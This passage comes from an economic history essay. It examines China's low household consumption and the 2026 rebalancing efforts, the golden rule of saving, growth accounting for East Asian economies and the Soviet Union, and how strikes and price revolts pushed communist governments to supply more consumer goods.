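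Official GDP figures may also be wrong. *China's Economy* (2025), by the American research firm Rhodium Group, disputes the official picture of a resilient domestic economy. If GDP were 5 per cent smaller and consumption were correctly measured, consumption's share of GDP would be 42 per cent. Undercounting could make small differences between countries meaningless, but it could not explain away a gap of 20 points.

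### Rebalancing in late 2026

China's leaders have promised for two decades to shift growth towards household consumption. The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–30), published in March 2026, again gives consumption a prominent place. A month earlier the IMF had called the shift China's overriding priority. It estimated that its recommendations could raise consumption by about 4 percentage points of GDP over five years. Doubling rural social spending would contribute 2.4 points and giving migrants urban status 0.6. The rest would come from measures such as tax reform and help for buyers of unfinished flats.

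The rural estimate is the least certain. In BOFIT's summary, extra social spending of about 1 per cent of GDP, together with hukou reform, raises consumption by 3 per cent of GDP. For that to happen, people would have to spend the new benefits and also cut their precautionary saving by more than the benefits were worth. That is possible if a reliable pension removes a large fear, but the evidence comes from places where spending changed much less.

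Even if the whole programme worked, households would consume only about 44 per cent of GDP. To reach that share, their consumption would have to grow about 2 percentage points a year faster than output. In 2026 it has grown more slowly than output. The statistics bureau's survey shows that real consumption per head rose by 2.7 per cent in the first nine months, although real income rose by 4.4 per cent. GDP grew by 4.3 per cent in the second quarter and 4.5 per cent in the third, according to ABC News' *China's economy accelerates on robust exports as domestic weakness persists* (2026).

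Final consumption, which includes government consumption, contributed 46.7 per cent of growth in those nine months, according to Xinhua's *China's retail sales strengthen in first three quarters as consumption upgrading continues* (2026). That is less than its share of GDP, about 57 per cent, so the share was falling. Xinhua's *China's retail sales of goods, services up 2.5 pct* (2026) reports that retail sales of consumer goods, including restaurant meals, were only 0.4 per cent higher in October than a year earlier. Services did better, with sales up 4.9 per cent over ten months.

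Investment absorbs less of the difference than it used to. Housing investment fell from 12.3 per cent of GDP in 2020 to 6.1 per cent in 2025, and EconoTimes' *China Retail Sales Growth Slows to 0.4% as Investment Decline Deepens* (2026) reports that property investment fell a further 21.6 per cent in the first ten months of 2026. Much of the growth now comes from exports. The Straits Times' *China's trade surplus soars past $1 trillion as AI boom powers exports* (2026) reports that exports in October were 35.2 per cent higher than a year before and that the trade surplus for ten months reached 1.04 trillion dollars. Foreign companies building AI data centres bought much of this output. The economist Eswar Prasad, quoted by ABC News, thinks an economy of China's size can't rely on foreign demand for long.

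Weak demand at home had also pushed prices down for three years. The GDP deflator, the broadest measure of prices, began rising again in the second quarter of 2026, but Smith and Calonzo attribute this to the global rise in energy costs rather than to consumer demand in *'Bad inflation' ends China's record streak of price declines*. The October figures in Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) support them. Consumer prices were 0.7 per cent higher than a year earlier. Petrol added 0.63 percentage points to that rate, and computers, phones and data storage added 0.26. Without these goods, consumer prices would have fallen slightly.

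### A goal or a by-product?

China's present leaders have made raising household consumption an official aim. Unlike Stalin, they do not seem to treat it as a drain on resources to be minimized. Chinese shoppers with money can buy almost anything, and factories compete to supply it.

China's government has spent far more on industrial policy than on encouraging households to consume. In 2025 it issued 300 billion yuan of bonds, worth about 0.2 per cent of GDP, for a trade-in programme that subsidises new cars, appliances and industrial machinery. The IMF estimates that industrial policy costs twenty times as much. The Asia Society calls even the trade-in subsidies industrial policy in disguise, because they help manufacturers upgrade their products.

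The Asia Society thinks real rebalancing would mean accepting growth of only 2 or 3 per cent a year and moving income from local governments and state firms to households, who might not spend it on the technologies the party favours. Even so, it expects the consumption share to reach 46 to 48 per cent within five years. That looks optimistic, because the share seems to have fallen in 2026.

Low consumption is therefore best described as a by-product. The government has known about it for 20 years and has so far preferred it to the consequences of ending it. The official case for change is also partly about the state's own needs. In an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, the planning commission argued that strong consumer demand is now essential to national security because it would help keep society stable in "extreme circumstances".

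## Does consumption given up today return as higher consumption later?

Chinese families who save a third of their income expect to spend it one day, and Soviet planners promised that steel mills would eventually bring better food and more clothes. Investment can raise later consumption, but only up to a point. A country with more machines must spend more each year replacing them, and eventually another machine costs more to maintain than it adds to output.

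### The golden rule of saving

The American economist Edmund Phelps worked out in 1961 where this point lies. He used a model by Robert Solow in which output per worker, y, depends on capital per worker, k:

y = k^α

Here α is capital's share of income, the part of output that goes to the owners of machines and buildings. Each year a fraction δ of the capital wears out and the workforce grows at the rate n, so the country has to invest (n + δ)k per worker just to keep everyone as well equipped as before. If it always invests a fraction s of its output, capital per worker settles where investment exactly covers this need. Economists call this the steady state. Output and consumption per worker are then

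y = (s/(n + δ))^(α/(1 − α)) and c = (1 − s)y

Investing more raises y but leaves a smaller fraction of it to consume. An extra unit of capital adds αy/k to output and requires n + δ of investment a year, so it is worth having until the two are equal, which means

αy = (n + δ)k

The left side is capital's income and the right side is investment, so steady-state consumption is highest when the country invests the same share of output as capital earns. According to HET Website's *Neoclassical Optimal Growth*, economists call this the golden rule because each generation treats the others as it would want to be treated.

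With a capital share of 0.35, the steady states look like this:

| Share of output invested | Output per head | Consumption per head |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 125 | 100 |
| 35% | 169 | 110 |
| 50% | 205 | 102 |
| 70% | 245 | 74 |

A country that raises investment from 20 to 50 per cent of output ends up producing 64 per cent more and consuming 2 per cent more.

The table doesn't show how long the gains take to arrive. Suppose capital wears out at 5 per cent a year, the workforce grows at 3 per cent, and the country raises investment from 20 to 35 per cent of output all at once. Consumption per head drops from 100 to 81 and takes about 19 years to get back to 100. Total consumption per head since the start takes almost 50 years to catch up with what it would have been without the change, and by then many of the people who made the sacrifice are dead. The economists Tjalling Koopmans and David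 Cass accepted the golden rule but denied that following it was optimal. A planner who gives less weight to consumption in the distant future should invest less than the rule prescribes.

Consumption given up to push capital permanently above the golden-rule level never returns as higher consumption later, so nobody has a reason to go beyond that level. If a country that invests 50 per cent cuts back to 35, consumption jumps from 102 to 133 and then drifts down to 110, so every generation gains. Ray's *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* discusses the general result that keeping capital permanently above the golden-rule level is inefficient.

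### Forced saving in East Asia

South Korea raised investment from about 5 per cent of GDP in the early 1950s to nearly 40 per cent in 1991, according to *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young, 1994). Investment rose from 11 per cent in 1960 to 47 per cent in 1984 in Singapore, and from around 10 per cent in the early 1950s to 27 per cent in 1975 in Taiwan. Japan was investing 38 per cent by 1989.

People saved more partly because their incomes were growing fast, but their governments also pushed them to save. Singapore did this most directly, through a compulsory savings scheme called the Central Provident Fund. Contributions were 10 per cent of wages when it began in 1955 and 50 per cent in 1984, split equally between worker and employer. The money belonged to the workers, who could draw it in old age or, from 1968, use it to buy a government-built flat.

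South Korea's government took over the commercial banks in 1961 and steered cheap loans to industry, especially exporters, while families struggled to borrow. It also campaigned against luxuries and kept out many foreign consumer goods. Korean factories exported colour televisions for several years before the government let them sell any at home in 1980. Japan ran savings campaigns through schools and women's groups, exempted small deposits from tax and left little bank credit for consumers. Taiwan paid savers high interest rates, but until the early 1970s it also made farmers trade rice for fertiliser on poor terms, much as the Soviet state had underpaid for grain.

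The next table shows roughly how consumption changed. The output growth figures come from Allen for Japan and from Fernald and Neiman (2011) for the other economies, and the consumption shares are rounded.

| | Output per head grew | Household consumption, % of GDP | Consumption per head grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1950–89 | 9.5 times | 60, then 55 | about 9 times |
| Taiwan, 1960–96 | 11 times | 70, then 60 | about 10 times |
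| South Korea, 1960–96 | 10 times | 85, then 55 | 6 to 7 times |
| Singapore, 1960–96 | 7.5 times | 90, then 40 | about 3 times |

Singapore held consumption down the most and got the smallest increase, though its households still consumed far more at the end of the period than at the beginning. The figures make Singapore look somewhat worse than it was, because they count the flats that people bought with their provident fund savings as investment rather than consumption.

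Young estimates that capital earned about 53 per cent of income in Singapore, 32 per cent in South Korea and 29 per cent in Taiwan, excluding farming in the last two. On these figures, Singapore stayed below the golden rule even in 1984, and so did Taiwan, while South Korea had passed it by 1991. The comparison is rough because the rule describes a steady state and none of these economies was in one.

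### Perspiration or inspiration?

If a country grows only by adding machines and workers, it eventually runs into the limit in Solow's model. Productivity growth can raise consumption for as long as it continues. Economists separate the two with growth accounting:

growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour + productivity growth

Nobody measures the last term directly. It is whatever growth remains after subtracting the other two, and economists call it total factor productivity growth. Young applied the method to four economies, counting a better-educated worker as more labour:

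| Per cent a year | Output | From capital | From labour | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The figures for South Korea and Taiwan exclude farming. Added capital and labour account for at least two-thirds of growth in every economy and for all of it in Singapore. Productivity grew at rates that were ordinary for rich countries and Latin America. Taiwan's figure of 2.4 per cent may be too high, because its statisticians assumed that government employees were becoming more productive every year. Without that assumption, Young gets 1.9 per cent.

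Krugman (1994), in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, made these results famous by calling Singapore's growth the "economic twin" of growth in Stalin's Soviet Union. Between 1966 and 1990 the employed share of Singapore's population rose from 27 to 51 per cent, and it could not double again. Investment had risen from 11 per cent of output to more than 40, and Krugman thought a further rise to 70 would be ridiculous. In the steady-state table above, a country that invests 70 per cent of its output consumes less than one that invests 20. Krugman concluded that Singapore could not keep up its past growth rates. He made an exception for Japan, which had raised both its inputs and its efficiency.

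Krugman was right that growth from added inputs has to slow down, but his comparison of Singapore with Stalin's Soviet Union is a poor guide to consumption. Even on Young's figures, Singapore's households gained a great deal, because a worker with better machines produces more whether or not total factor productivity grows. Krugman also attributed Soviet growth almost entirely to inputs. *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* puts Soviet productivity growth in the 1950s at 2.8 per cent a year and finds that the pattern of growth in that decade closely resembled those of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan during their booms, except that the Soviet boom lasted only ten years.

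### Why Hsieh got a different answer

Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, measured productivity from wages and the return on capital. All output goes to somebody, so it equals the return on capital times the amount of capital, plus the wage times the amount of labour. Writing this in growth rates and subtracting the growth of capital and labour gives

productivity growth = α × growth of the return on capital + (1 − α) × growth of wages

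If a country's statistics are consistent, both formulas must give the same result. Both give 2.3 per cent a year for Hong Kong, and their results for South Korea are close, at 1.7 and 1.9. Young's method gives 2.1 for Taiwan and −0.5 for Singapore, while Hsieh's gives 3.7 and 1.8.

The disagreement over Singapore is mostly about the return on capital. In Young's data, capital grew 3 percentage points a year faster than output, while capital's share of income hardly changed. The return on each unit of capital must then have fallen by 3 per cent a year, or by about half over 24 years. Hsieh found that market returns stayed constant. With a constant return, the formula gives about +1.3 instead of Young's −0.3.

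Fernald and Neiman explain how both sets of data could be accurate. Singapore gave favoured firms cheap loans and tax breaks, so they could profitably use capital that earned less and less. Hsieh's market returns applied only to the firms without them. Monopoly profits were also shrinking, which pushed down the return in the national accounts. After allowing for both effects, Fernald and Neiman estimate that technology got slightly worse, which is close to Young's result. The favoured firms increased their output by nearly 10 per cent a year for two decades without becoming more efficient.

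This seems the best explanation so far, and it weakens the golden-rule finding that Singapore did not invest too much. If part of the 53 per cent of income that went to capital was monopoly profit, the golden-rule investment share was lower than that figure implies, and Singapore may have exceeded it.

Hsieh's method also shows who received the gains. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry (2010) applied it to 1997–2009 and again found faster productivity growth than the usual method does. Most of the improvement came from higher returns on capital. Real wages grew much more slowly, so households that lived on wages would have seen little of the gains.

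### The Soviet slowdown

The Soviet Union kept investing heavily after 1970 but got less and less for it. Allen reproduces these estimates:

| Growth, % a year | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (GNP) | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Capital | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Labour | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Productivity | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

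One cause was the end of the surplus labour that had staffed the new factories of the 1930s. By the 1970s nearly everyone had a job. Unfilled vacancies on factories' first shift rose from 1 per cent in 1960 to 12.2 per cent in 1985. A research director at Gosplan reported in the 1970s that 10 to 12 per cent of new equipment stood unused because there was nobody to run it.

A country that is short of workers can still grow by giving each of them more capital, if capital can do the work of labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Estimates for rich market economies are often around 1. Martin Weitzman, an American economist, estimated it at 0.403 for the Soviet Union in 1970. The difference is enormous when capital piles up, as a calculation with a starting capital share of 0.35 shows:

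| Capital per worker | Output per worker, elasticity 1 | Output per worker, elasticity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 times as much | 127 | 119 |
| 4 times as much | 162 | 128 |
| 8 times as much | 207 | 131 |

With the lower elasticity, output per worker can never exceed 133, however many machines the country builds. The golden rule also sets a much lower limit on investment. When capital per worker has quadrupled, capital's share of output has fallen from 35 per cent to about 6, so a country that invests more than 6 per cent of output to maintain that level has too much capital.

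Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, supported Weitzman with data up to 1987. They found that the gap between capital growth and output growth was no larger in the Soviet Union than in Japan or South Korea. In their view, the Soviet Union suffered more from diminishing returns because its capital was a poor substitute for labour. If they are right, productivity growth never collapsed, and the last row of the first table falls because the calculation wrongly assumes an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.

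The estimate is less certain than it first appeared. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in how Easterly and Fischer had modelled technical progress. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, reports that correcting it raises the elasticity from 0.37 to 0.75, with a much wider margin of error, and makes estimated productivity growth decline after all. Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism in their *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008) but still found a low elasticity with a modified model. Saul gets 0.69 just by switching to another set of output and labour figures. An elasticity below 1 is plausible, but the data are not enough to establish whether it was as low as 0.4.

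### Steel, Siberia and missiles

Allen thinks the estimate of 0.4 is misleading. When a country wastes its investment, its statistics show capital rising without any rise in output, which looks the same as capital being a poor substitute for labour. He blames the waste on two decisions of the 1960s. Planners began rebuilding old factories instead of replacing them with new ones, and they invested heavily in Siberia as the mines and oil fields in the European part of the country ran down.

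Steel is his main example. Japan built nine large new mills on the coast and became the world's most efficient producer. Soviet productivity also rose while the country was building new mills. But by the following decade about 80 per cent of Soviet steel investment went into re-equipping and expanding existing plants. Between 1975 and 1985 the Soviet industry's capital grew by 55 per cent and its workforce by 9 per cent, but its output grew by only 10 per cent.

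Waste on this scale can wipe out the return on saving. The golden-rule table includes a country that invests 35 per cent of its output. If half of that investment produces nothing, consumption settles at 76, compared with 100 in a country that invests 20 per cent and uses it well.

The CIA estimated that Soviet defence spending also rose, from 12 per cent of GDP in the late 1960s to 16 per cent in the early 1980s. Allen calculates that moving the extra 4 points into investment would have raised investment only from 36 to 40 per cent of GDP, too little to make much difference. He thinks the arms race did more harm by drawing engineers and researchers away from civilian industry. If this diversion caused the entire fall in productivity growth, it explains more than half of the slowdown. That is an upper limit, because the money wasted on old plants and Siberia also lowered measured productivity.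 Easterly and Fischer found only a modest effect from defence spending.

### Where consumption caught up

The amount of saving does not explain why Japanese households ended up so much better off than Soviet ones. Between 1950 and 1989, investment rose from 22 to 35 per cent of output in the Soviet Union and from 17 to 38 per cent in Japan. Over those years output per head grew 2.5 times in the Soviet Union and 9.5 times in Japan, and the Soviet consumption share was falling as well. Military effort does not clearly distinguish the successful economies from the others either, since South Korea and Taiwan kept large conscript armies.

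What the investment produced mattered more. A Soviet steel mill could count on other state factories to take its steel, while a Korean shipyard had to find foreign buyers who could also order from Japan. If the shipyard failed, the government found out within a few years and could give the next cheap loan to another company. Park and Lau (2015) describe a school of economists who credit East Asia's success to export promotion and learning foreign technology, in contrast to those who, like Young, stress accumulation.

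Exports also gave these countries a way around the problem in Feldman's model, where nobody can turn a rolling mill into a loom. A country that can sell its ships abroad can import cloth. The Soviet Union used oil exports to pay for much of the grain it imported in the 1970s and 1980s, but it could sell few of its machines in the West.

Export sales are an imperfect test of whether a firm uses capital well. They show that somebody wants the goods at the price, but a subsidised firm can sell abroad at a loss and recover the money from customers at home, as Korean carmakers did. Many of the firms that Singapore favoured were foreign-owned, and they kept exporting for two decades while using capital less and less efficiently. Singapore's households funded part of that capital through their compulsory savings.

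## When did people force communist rulers to produce more for them?

Households in the Soviet Union and communist Eastern Europe could not vote on how much output went to investment and arms. But workers could strike, and several times between 1932 and 1980 they did so on a large scale after the state cut rations, raised prices or demanded more work for the same pay.

| Place and date | What changed | Who acted | Deaths | What the government conceded |
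|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanovo region, April 1932 | Rations cut by 31–47% | 16,000–20,000 textile workers | At least 1 | Rations restored in one town; food markets legalised |
| Plzeň, June 1953 | Currency reform; end of rationing | Škoda engineering workers | None confirmed | Price cuts that autumn |
| East Berlin, then all East Germany, June 1953 | Work norms raised by 10% | Building workers, then up to a million people | At least 55 | Norm increase cancelled; price cuts |
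| Poznań, June 1956 | High norms, overcharged taxes | Engineering workers, then about 100,000 people | At least 57 | Tax refunds; later, higher wages |
| Novocherkassk, June 1962 | Meat up by a third, butter by a quarter | Several thousand locomotive workers and supporters | 24–26 | Extra food for the city; the new prices stayed |
| Polish coast, December 1970 | Meat up by almost a fifth | Shipyard workers | About 45 | New party leader; increase cancelled in 1971 |
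| Radom, Ursus and Płock, June 1976 | Meat up by about 69% | Workers at about 100 factories | 2 | Increase cancelled within a day |
| Poland, July–August 1980 | Better meat moved to dearer shops | About 700,000 strikers | None | Higher pay; an independent trade union |

### Ivanovo, 1932

The Ivanovo region, north-east of Moscow, was the centre of the Soviet textile industry. Rossman, in *Strikes against Stalin 1930s Russia*, uses secret police and party files to reconstruct the strike in Teikovo, one of the region's mill towns. When workers asked the factory director about the cut in rations, he told them it was a state decree and there was nothing to explain. Three days later, more than 4,000 people gathered in the town square.

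The strikers' main demand was to get their March rations back. Their most influential leader, a Red Army veteran named Vasilii Shishkin, opposed speakers who called for overthrowing the regime. After almost a week without an answer, about 3,000 people set off on foot for the city of Ivanovo, 30 kilometres away. Officials blocked the road and sent most of them home by train. The police arrested the leaders, and Shishkin received three years' exile in Kazakhstan.

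The strike in nearby Vichuga was more violent. According to *Vichuga uprising 1932* (2007), the left-wing website libcom's summary of Rossman's research, strikers beat the chief of police unconscious and stormed the secret police building. Officers fired into the crowd and killed one person. Stalin sent Lazar Kaganovich, one of his closest deputies, who ordered everyone back to work. But the regional party committee then restored the rations and promised more food.

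The government then made national concessions. In May 1932 it legalised markets where collective farms and peasants could sell food, and in October it raised industrial wages. It also moved substantial resources from heavy to light industry. Rossman thinks these measures helped hundreds of thousands of working-class families survive the famine. Harsh new laws against theft and absenteeism that year also made further resistance more dangerous.

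But restoring a ration did not produce more grain, and the harvest was shrinking. The villagers who starved that winter could not press for food by shutting down a mill.

### From Plzeň to Novocherkassk

Czechoslovakia announced a currency reform on 30 May 1953. The reform divided wages and prices by five but most cash by fifty. Someone who held 10,000 crowns in notes received about 254 new crowns but needed at least 2,000 to keep the same purchasing power. Workers at the Škoda works in Plzeň walked out on 1 June, and demonstrators occupied the town hall until troops and party militia drove them out.

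East Germany's government had just dropped several unpopular policies on Moscow's orders, but it kept a 10 per cent increase in work norms, the amount people had to produce for their basic pay. Anyone who went on working at the same speed would have earned about 9 per cent less. Building workers in East Berlin struck on 16 June 1953. The government cancelled the increase the same day, but by the next morning the strikers were also demanding free elections, and Soviet tanks ended the revolt. Moscow soon agreed to stop taking reparations from East Germany, which left more output in the country.

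In 1956, after months of complaints about work norms and taxes, workers in Poznań marched into the city and the army fired on them. By October Poland had a new party leader, Władysław Gomułka, who raised wages and let peasants leave the collective farms. Hungary's revolution began that month, though its main demands were political. About 2,500 Hungarians died when Soviet troops crushed it.

Six years later the Soviet government raised its own food prices. The state was paying farms less for meat than it cost to produce, so they had little reason to supply more, and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, needed money to pay them better. Meduza's *The Novocherkassk massacre* (2017) recounts that on 31 May 1962 the radio announced that meat would cost a third more and butter 25 per cent more. Felcher's *A Massacre under Khrushchev* adds that factories were raising output quotas at the same time, which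 cut pay. At the Novocherkassk locomotive works, pay for a given amount of work reportedly fell by 30 per cent. A worker there who produced as much as before could afford only about half as much meat.

Workers blocked the railway and marched to the party's headquarters, where soldiers opened fire. Siegelbaum's *Novocherkassk Massacre* counts 24 dead, and Euromaidan Press' *Novocherkassk shootings displayed everything one needs to know about Soviet regime* (2018) counts 26. Courts convicted 114 people, and the state executed seven of them. The government kept the price increase, but no Soviet leader dared raise the state price of meat again until 1991.

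### Poland's three price revolts

Polish workers won larger concessions each time they protested. In December 1970, two weeks before Christmas, Gomułka's government raised food prices. Shipyard workers in Gdańsk, Gdynia and Szczecin protested in the streets, and troops killed about 45 people. Gomułka lost his post within days. His successor, Edward Gierek, at first kept the new prices, but cancelled the increases after textile workers in Łódź, most of them women, went on strike in February 1971.

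The price freeze that followed made the next increase much bigger. In June 1976 the government tried to raise meat prices by 69 per cent on average, and gave up after one day of strikes. In July 1980 it tried to raise prices less visibly by moving the better cuts of meat to special shops that charged more. Strikes spread across the country. This time the Gdańsk workers stayed inside their shipyard and elected a committee to negotiate. On 31 August the government signed an agreement that allowed an independent trade union, Solidarity, which soon had nearly 10 million members.

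### Why strikes and price rises frightened governments

Large factories had already brought together thousands of people with the same employer and the same grievance. In Teikovo, weavers walked from one workshop to the next and stopped the machines. Shipyards and locomotive works also made things the state wanted for itself. Soldiers could clear a street by shooting, but clearing an occupied shipyard risked wrecking it and would not get the ships built.

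When a communist government announced a higher fixed price on the radio, everyone in the country had a reason to protest on the same day, and they knew the government had made the decision. In a market, the price of meat rises shop by shop, and a customer may blame the butcher or the harvest.

A government that feared unrest had good reason to let meat run short rather than raise its price, because people disagreed about who was to blame for shortages. The CIA's *Consumer Frustrations and the Soviet Regime* (1979), a secret assessment, found that Soviet citizens usually blamed corruption, bad management, foreign aid or each other's laziness. A Moscow taxi driver told an American diplomat that meat vanished from the shops whenever the country got involved overseas. Few people questioned the priority given to heavy industry and arms.

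Strikes also embarrassed rulers who claimed to govern for the workers. When Ivanovo officials reported the "strikes" of 1932 to Moscow, somebody there changed "strikes" to "events" and "strike movement" to an "assault" on party and Soviet organisations.

Higher prices did not always cause a revolt. Hungary raised meat prices by about 30 per cent in 1976 without serious unrest. Its government had warned people in advance and paid them some compensation, and its shops were better stocked than Poland's.

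By the 1970s Soviet workers could also quietly press for more by changing jobs. Labour was scarce, so they could leave for a factory that offered better pay or a flat. About 70 per cent of those who changed jobs got a raise, according to the newspaper *Pravda*. One Soviet economist estimated that an average of 28 working days were lost with each change.

### More for consumers after Stalin

Stalin died in March 1953. In August the new prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, promised a sharp increase in consumer goods within two or three years, lower taxes on peasants and better prices for farm produce. Khrushchev accused him of neglecting heavy industry and helped force him out in 1955, but then made even bigger promises. In 1957 he said the Soviet Union would soon overtake the United States in meat, milk and butter per head.

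The revolts in Plzeň and East Berlin probably encouraged this turn, but they cannot be its only cause, because the new leaders had begun easing Stalin's policies before either revolt. They were also giving up mass terror, so they needed other ways to get people to work and obey.

Housing was one of the largest gains. Ellison, Johnson and Raynes (1984), in *The Quality of Life in the Soviet Union*, report that the country built 2.2 million homes a year from 1957, mostly flats with very low rents. Living space per head almost doubled between 1951 and 1975. But about a quarter of townspeople still shared a flat with other households in the late 1970s, and some families waited ten years or more for their own. Since new flats count as investment, the consumption share understates how much households gained from this programme.

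Other governments in the bloc made similar choices. After crushing the 1956 revolution, Hungary's leader, János Kádár, did not bring back compulsory farm deliveries, and from 1968 he gave firms more freedom to decide what to make. East Germany's leaders promised in 1958 to overtake West Germany in consumption of the main foods and consumer goods within three years. They failed, and in 1961 they built the Berlin Wall to stop people leaving. From 1971 Erich Honecker tried again with a large housing programme and fixed prices for basic goods.

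Soviet grain policy changed even more. Stalin's government had exported grain while people starved, in 1932 and again in 1946. When the harvest failed in 1963, Khrushchev bought about 10 million tonnes abroad and sold gold to pay for it. In some years of the early 1980s the country imported more than 40 million tonnes. Much of this grain fed livestock, because people now expected meat.

### How much did Soviet households gain?

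The CIA report estimates the growth of consumption per head, including health and education:

| Growth per head, % a year | 1961–65 | 1966–70 | 1971–75 | 1976–78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All consumption | 2.3 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Food | 1.6 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Clothing and other soft goods | 1.7 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Durable goods | 4.2 | 9.3 | 10.1 | 7.2 |

This comes to 3.6 per cent a year in the 1960s and about 2.6 per cent in the 1970s. The report is less clear about the 1950s. It says consumption per head rose "by more than 250 percent" between 1951 and 1975, which would require almost 9 per cent growth a year before 1960. A rise *to* about 250 per cent of the 1951 level fits its other figures much better, and implies 4 or 5 per cent growth a year in the 1950s.

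These gains changed daily life. The share of Soviet families with a television rose from 8 per cent in 1960 to 74 per cent in 1975, and the share with a refrigerator rose from 4 per cent to 62 per cent. By then, people ate half as many potatoes as in 1951 and more than twice as much meat.

Consumption's share of output still fell by nine percentage points between 1950 and 1980, on Ofer's figures, but the decline seems to have slowed or stopped after 1960. Bond and Levine, in *Soviet domestic economy 1980s*, put annual growth between 1960 and 1982 at 2.6 per cent for consumption per head and 3.9 per cent for total output. The population grew by about 1 per cent a year, so total consumption grew almost as fast as output, and its share would have fallen by only about two points. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, finds that consumption per head rose by some 70 per cent under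 Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982, while output per head rose by about half, which would mean the share went up. Neither result fits easily with both Ofer's shares and the rapid growth of consumption in the 1950s, so it is uncertain when the share fell.

Soviet households gained because the economy was growing, not because military spending fell. According to Ofer, military spending rose from perhaps less than 10 per cent of GNP in the late 1950s to 15 to 17 per cent in the early 1980s. Another CIA estimate puts it at about 14 per cent, with little change since 1965. Household gains slowed when economic growth slowed. Harrison finds that three-quarters of the improvement under Brezhnev came in the first half of his rule.

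### Was there a social contract?

Kagarlitsky, in *Perestroika*, notes that the Soviet Union had almost no major strikes or disturbances comparable to Novocherkassk under Brezhnev. Many scholars attribute this to an unwritten "social contract". Cook and Dimitrov (2017), in *The Social Contract Revisited*, describe it as the state providing secure jobs, social services, cheap housing and consumer goods in exchange for people staying politically quiet. Ludlam, in *Reform and the Redefinition of the Social Contract under Gorbachev*, writes that it mainly suited less educated manual workers and left the population without political power.

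Cook (1993), in *The Soviet Social Contract and Why It Failed*, tested the thesis by looking for times when leaders had to spend more or sacrifice other policies to keep their side of the bargain. A government that protects jobs and prices only when this requires little sacrifice may have other reasons for doing so. Cook found such times in case studies of job security, retail prices and social services, and concluded that the pattern supports the thesis for the Brezhnev years.

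The Soviet government also responded to local protests. According to a CIA report, brief strikes over food in the 1970s always ended with the authorities sending temporary supplies. In 1976, some workers in Tula, an industrial city south of Moscow, reportedly refused their bonuses because there was nothing to buy. Brezhnev went there to give a speech a few months later.

But this evidence is about what rulers did. It doesn't show that workers stayed quiet because of it, and critics of the thesis can point to other reasons:

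- **Repression.** In 1977 a Ukrainian coal miner, Vladimir Klebanov, founded an independent trade union, and the authorities put him in a psychiatric hospital. The KGB, the security police, often warned people before arresting them, so it could prevent protests without many trials.
- **Ideology and habit.** Many people believed that socialism protected them from unemployment and that high military spending prevented another war. One emigrant recalled that people welcomed new weapons like "Christmas presents". According to one rumour, a food strike in Donetsk collapsed when the strikers heard that an American radio station might report it.

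Cook has accepted part of the criticism. The Moscow Times' *The Dynamic Side of the Leonid Brezhnev Era* (2011) reports that she called the word "contract" misleading because Soviet citizens had no choice.

If supplies kept people quiet, unrest should have increased when supplies stopped improving. The CIA expected this increase in unrest by the mid-1980s. Consumption per head had stopped growing by about 1982, but no wave of strikes followed. Hundreds of thousands of miners did strike in July 1989, partly over shortages of food and soap, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev had relaxed repression. Wegren, in *The Rise, Fall and Post-Soviet Transformation of the Rural Social Contract*, observes that villagers also stayed quiet after 1991, even though state support fell and their living standards plunged. He explains this by a new social contract. But if people are quiet both when the state provides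 for them and when it stops, it is hard to tell a contract from resignation.

Poland is also evidence against the thesis that workers simply traded obedience for meat. Poles ate more meat than Soviet citizens but revolted far more often. They also had an independent Catholic Church and more experience of successful protest. The thesis therefore explains why the rulers spent as they did better than why workers stayed quiet. Brezhnev's government clearly feared the consequences of breaking such a bargain, though its citizens may not have thought they had made one.

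### What the price freezes cost

A frozen price costs the state more every year. Suppose a kilogram of meat costs 2 roubles to produce and sells for 1.80, so the subsidy is 20 kopecks. If production costs rise by 3 per cent a year, after 20 years a kilogram costs 3.61 roubles to produce and needs a subsidy of 1.81. If people also eat twice as much meat, the total subsidy is 18 times as large. The government froze prices to avoid announcing increases, but to cover its costs it would now have to double the price overnight.

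Under Brezhnev, as Harrison notes, farming received more from the rest of the economy than it contributed. This reversed Stalin's policy of taking resources from the countryside to fund industry. Low prices also lengthened the queues, which offset part of what people had won.

The Soviet leadership tried only briefly to change its priorities. The five-year plan for 1971–75, which it drew up around the time of the Polish shipyard revolt, set a higher growth target for consumer goods than for producer goods, but the economy missed the target. In 1979 the CIA expected military spending to keep growing by 4 or 5 per cent a year and investment by 3 or 4 per cent, which would leave consumption growing by less than 1 per cent a year by the mid-1980s.

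Smaller countries could put off the choice by borrowing. In Poland after 1970, Gierek bought Western machinery on credit, hoping to repay the loans with exports, and also imported grain and animal feed. Real wages rose by about 40 per cent in five years, and meat consumption rose from 53 kilograms per head in 1970 to 70 in 1975. The exports fell short, and by 1980 Poland owed Western lenders more than 20 billion dollars. East Germany also fell into debt. In October 1989 its chief planner, Gerhard Schürer, told the leadership that just to stop the debt growing, they would have to cut living standards by 25 to 30 per cent the following year, which would make the country ungovernable.

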